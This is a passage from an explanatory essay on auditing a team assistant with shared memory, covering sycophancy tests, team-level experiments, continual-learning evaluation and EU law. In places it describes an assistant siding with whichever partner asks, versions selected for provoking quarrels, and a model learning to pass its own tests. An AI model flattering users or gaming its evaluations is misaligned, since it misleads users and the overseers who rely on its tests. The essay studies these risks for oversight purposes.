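Two partners' real accounts leave out different facts, so a fair-minded friend who heard only one account might also side with whoever gave it. To isolate the model's tendency to side with the asker, the tester can keep the facts identical and change only who tells the story. Real accounts are better for estimating how often partners would get conflicting advice.

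When each user's memory is separate, the model has only one person's account at a time, which could explain why it backs both people. If it still backs both when cross-user memory puts the two accounts in its context, missing information doesn't explain it. Reversing the order in which the accounts arrive would show whether the model favours whoever complained first.

### Experiments on whole teams

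Neither test shows whether Ana and Ben end up treating each other differently. To find out, a company could randomly assign whole teams to different memory settings and compare how teammates get on. The settings could be separate memories, a shared store with strict permissions, and a fully pooled store.

Assigning individuals instead would hide much of the effect. Take the earlier model of coldness, in which each partner returns half of the other's, and suppose a memory setting directly makes each person who has it colder by 1. If both partners have it, each ends up colder by 2. If the company flips a coin for each person, people with the setting average 1.67, because only half of them have a partner who also has it. People without it average 0.33, because half of them have a partner who has it and they return some of that partner's coldness. The difference is 1.33, a third less than the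 true effect of 2.

Researchers would also find it hard to test shared memory by giving it to only half a team. If Ana has it and Ben doesn't, her entries never reach his conversations, so the experiment can't show what happens when they do.

Assigning whole teams has a statistical cost. Teammates share a manager, a workload and an office mood, so their answers resemble each other and each extra person adds less information. Statisticians measure this with the design effect:

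design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the size of each team, and ρ is the correlation within teams, or the share of the variation in results that is between teams. With teams of 10 and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so a study of 1,000 users gives about as much information as one of 690 unrelated people. The equivalent would be about 909 people with teams of 3, and about 290 with departments of 50.

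A study that splits 690 people between two settings can detect a difference of roughly 0.15 standard deviations. That is just enough to detect an effect like the 0.17 that Velez and colleagues found when a chatbot gave slanted answers about social media. Detecting an effect as small as the 0.034 they found with hidden arguments would require about 20,000 users, or 2,000 teams. Only a large provider could run that study, and a null result from a smaller study would be little evidence against weak influence.

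The choice of outcome to measure matters as much as the number of teams. Use of the assistant is a poor measure because it can rise after a quarrel. Better measures include how teammates rate working together, how often they raise problems with each other directly, and whether anyone asks to change teams. The experiment on X's feed suggests that the company should also start its own experiment before teams first use shared memory.

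### When test results choose the next model

A company with good data on teams will be tempted to use it to pick the next version of its assistant. Spillovers between users would then affect which version is picked. If the company picks the version with the most active teams, it may pick one that provokes quarrels.

Measuring influence can quickly turn into selecting for it. Gleich and colleagues' paper on unknown networks gives the example of a platform that tracks daily engagement during a test and moves users between versions as results come in. The paper's own method estimates spillovers and exploits them in the same process. This is useful to a health agency distributing vaccines, but it is a weakness in an audit of an assistant that could benefit from quarrels between its users.

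A safer policy is to set a limit on harm in advance and reject any version that exceeds it, without ranking the versions that pass. The people training the model would learn only whether each version passed. This is still a form of selection, and it becomes unreliable if the company keeps testing new versions. If each harmful version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the company tests 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company should therefore record every attempt and repeat the experiment on new teams before release.

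Measuring relationships directly is better than measuring use, but a model selected for high teamwork ratings could learn to smooth over disagreements that partners need to have.

### Models that change after the test

All of these tests describe the assistant only as it is when they are run. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains why this is a problem for a model whose weights change during use. An evaluator tests one version of the model, but users then interact with a series of altered versions, and the evaluator's report gradually stops being accurate.

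In one of its examples, users push back when a coding assistant refuses a request, and many turn out to have legitimate reasons. A model that learns from their satisfaction refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it. Advice about colleagues could drift similarly. If Ana objects whenever the assistant mentions Ben's side and rates it higher when it stops, a model that passed the two-sided test in January could fail it by June.

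Retesting after every update is feasible for one model that everyone shares. Cursor's training loop takes about five hours, which allows roughly 34 updates a week. A two-sided test of 500 disputes needs 1,000 replies, so testing every update would take about 34,000 replies a week. But if 10,000 firms each have an assistant whose memory changes daily, retesting them after every change would take 70 million replies a week, and the content of each firm's memory is private.

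Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, agree that testing every step is infeasible when systems adapt often and separately to each user. The Oxford piece excludes saved memory because it is easier to undo than a change in the weights, but Pacchiardi and colleagues count memory as a form of continual learning because it changes how a system responds from one session to the next. Their broader definition is more useful in Ana and Ben's case, because one new memory entry can change the advice Ben gets even if the weights haven't changed since they were evaluated.

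They propose testing a system as it learns, as well as at the start. Before release, evaluators would put it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where it interacts with simulated users over many sessions and learns as it normally would. They would pause its learning at intervals to test it. For a team assistant, evaluators could simulate several hundred small firms over three months and run the memory comparison and the two-sided test at the end of each simulated week.

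A developer could then use the results to train a monitor to predict how a system's behaviour will change, based on its current state and the inputs it is about to receive. If the forecast looks bad or becomes too uncertain, the developer could pause learning or restore the system to an earlier state.

Pacchiardi and colleagues give two reasons why this might fail. Small differences may grow, as they do in weather forecasting, until two nearly identical firms have assistants that behave very differently. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, only some of which appear in the sandbox. Sandbox runs can prove that a danger exists but can't rule one out, however many go well. They think developers may be able to design systems to avoid these difficulties, for example by limiting how much experience a system accumulates, but nobody knows yet how serious the difficulties are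 in practice.

Learning can also change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked more about goblins after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. A test that measures only the trait a developer meant to adjust would miss a change in how the model treats absent colleagues.

Another problem with repeated testing, according to the Oxford piece, is that a model that learns from everything it encounters also learns from its tests, and may learn to pass them. Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing a copy and deleting it afterwards. The piece also suggests limiting how far a model may drift before it must be tested again, and keeping logs of what it learned. Its author described these ideas as undeveloped. Products with lasting memory have already arrived, but in January 2026 the author thought that large-scale continual learning in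 the leading models was still some way off.

### Who should hold the data

A tester who compares Ben's advice with and without Ana's complaint needs access to both her private entry and his private question, a combination that good permissions are meant to prevent. A team experiment also collects survey answers about who trusts whom, which some employers would want to see.

Even a study that collects no messages can reveal relationships. Gleich and colleagues' method reconstructs who affects whom from only each person's results and a record of how the experimenter treated them. In a simulation with 20 people, the median score for recovering the links was 0.98, where 1 means no missing or invented links. On the village network described earlier, it was 0.74. A company that logs each employee's daily use could in principle map influence among its staff in a similar way, though the method needs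 many rounds of deliberate experiments.

The employer seems the worst choice to hold this data, because a manager could use it against Ben. The assistant's maker already has the memory store, so it is the natural choice to run the memory comparison. It could automate the comparison, report only how often advice about colleagues changed, and delete the replies. But the maker has a commercial interest in a good result, so outsiders should be able to check its method.

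Independent researchers should keep the survey answers and give the employer and the maker only totals. Even totals are too revealing in Ana's firm, because if one of three partners reports a bad relationship, the other two can probably tell who it was. Small firms could take part in a study of many firms, but they shouldn't receive their own results. Using invented disputes for the two-sided test avoids most of these problems.

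### The EU's ban on manipulation

European law already restricts some of what these tests could uncover. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
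2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Those techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, whether to the person who made it, to another person or to a group.

If the assistant manipulates Ana into pushing Ben out of the firm, the harm to Ben counts even if he has never used the assistant, because the law covers harm to "another person." Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to the national authority.

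The provider does not have to intend the manipulation either. The guidelines include systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or by gaming human feedback. But they exclude manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. An assistant that damages a partnership as a side effect of flattering both partners might or might not qualify for this exclusion.

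The guidelines also draw on consumer law, under which even accurate information can be misleading if the way it is presented distorts a decision. This could apply to an assistant that tells Ben only the alarming parts of what Ana said.

Most damage to relationships probably wouldn't count as significant harm. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its significance depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A tense Friday meeting wouldn't qualify. Ben might have a case if the partnership collapsed, he lost his income, and the evidence linked this to the assistant's techniques. The Commission also says that authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover,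 whichever is higher.

Providers aren't responsible for outside events they could not reasonably foresee or control, such as unknown problems in a user's personal life. Cross-user memory could weaken that defence. If the assistant has stored Ana's grievance, Ben's worry about his father and their dispute over the client, the provider will find it harder to argue that it didn't know about the situation. No court appears to have ruled on this.

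Evidence from the three tests could count for or against a maker. A team experiment that found harm would help an authority show a causal link, so companies may be reluctant to run one. But the guidelines treat prior testing as one of the precautions a responsible provider takes.

The guidelines are not binding, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only on 2 August 2026. In its *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission said in May that member states were still designating their authorities and had little practical experience. Most of those it consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices. An amendment in July added bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material,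 but neither concerns manipulation.

Another ban in Article 5 may affect companies that monitor their staff's relationships. It prohibits AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so it generally doesn't stop an employer from analysing the tone of written messages.

### The Digital Services Act and chatbots

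The AI Act's ban applies to particular systems that cause serious harm. The Digital Services Act (DSA) instead requires very large online services to look for risks across their whole user base. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

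Under EU rules, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including effects on minors, fundamental rights, elections, and users' physical and mental well-being. It must also undergo annual independent audits and give approved researchers access to internal data (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). The Commission's list of risks doesn't include relationships between users, but a regulator could plausibly treat widespread damage to them as a risk to mental well-being or to the fundamental right to private and family life.

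It is less clear whether these duties cover the conversations in which people ask for advice. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT qualified because its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU. Much of ChatGPT's use involves no web search, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment, but they consider the question open. There is some reason for doubt, because the Commission earlier designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging.

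Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, finds the designation defensible but expects its effects to depend on how the Commission applies it, since ChatGPT doesn't work like an ordinary search engine. Team assistants are less likely to fall under the DSA's strictest duties, because a bot that serves a closed workspace is not a public search engine and in most cases has far fewer than 45 million users.

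If the duties reach chat, the most useful one for detecting influence may be Article 40(4), which lets vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using it to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could also request totals from a company's own team experiments. Article 40(12) is open to more researchers but covers only publicly accessible data, which excludes Ana's and Ben's private chats.

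### Rights over what others say about a person

Ben has rights over the entry "Ben misses deadlines" without having to prove manipulation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act and protects any information relating to an identifiable person, including opinions, whoever supplied it. In the 2017 Nowak case, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam were the candidate's personal data. The comments were also information about the examiner, just as the entry is information about both Ben and Ana.

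Under Article 15, Ben can ask for a copy of his data and for any available information about its source. In a business product, the request usually goes to the firm, which decides how to use the data, while the maker processes it on the firm's behalf. In a consumer product, the request usually goes to the maker. Article 14 may also require the firm to inform Ben before he asks, because the firm obtained his data from someone else, though there are exceptions.

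These rights conflict with Ana's expectation of confidence. Under the GDPR, Ben's right to a copy must not adversely affect the rights of others, so the firm might withhold part of the entry or remove Ana's name, though removing it would do little to hide her identity among three partners. A firm that lets its assistant store private complaints about colleagues should therefore warn users that those colleagues may be able to read some of them.

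Ben can also have inaccurate data corrected under Article 16. If the record says he missed two deadlines when he missed only one, the firm should correct it. He would find it harder to get "Ana thinks Ben is unreliable" corrected, because it can accurately record her opinion even if the opinion is unfair. He might object to the firm keeping it, or ask the firm to erase it under Article 17, but neither right is absolute, and the firm could argue that it has a legitimate reason to keep records about work.

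All of this works best for text that somebody can find. A search for Ben's name would miss the instruction "check the dates in drafts from the client team", although in a small firm that instruction may still relate to him. No search would find a habit in the model's weights.
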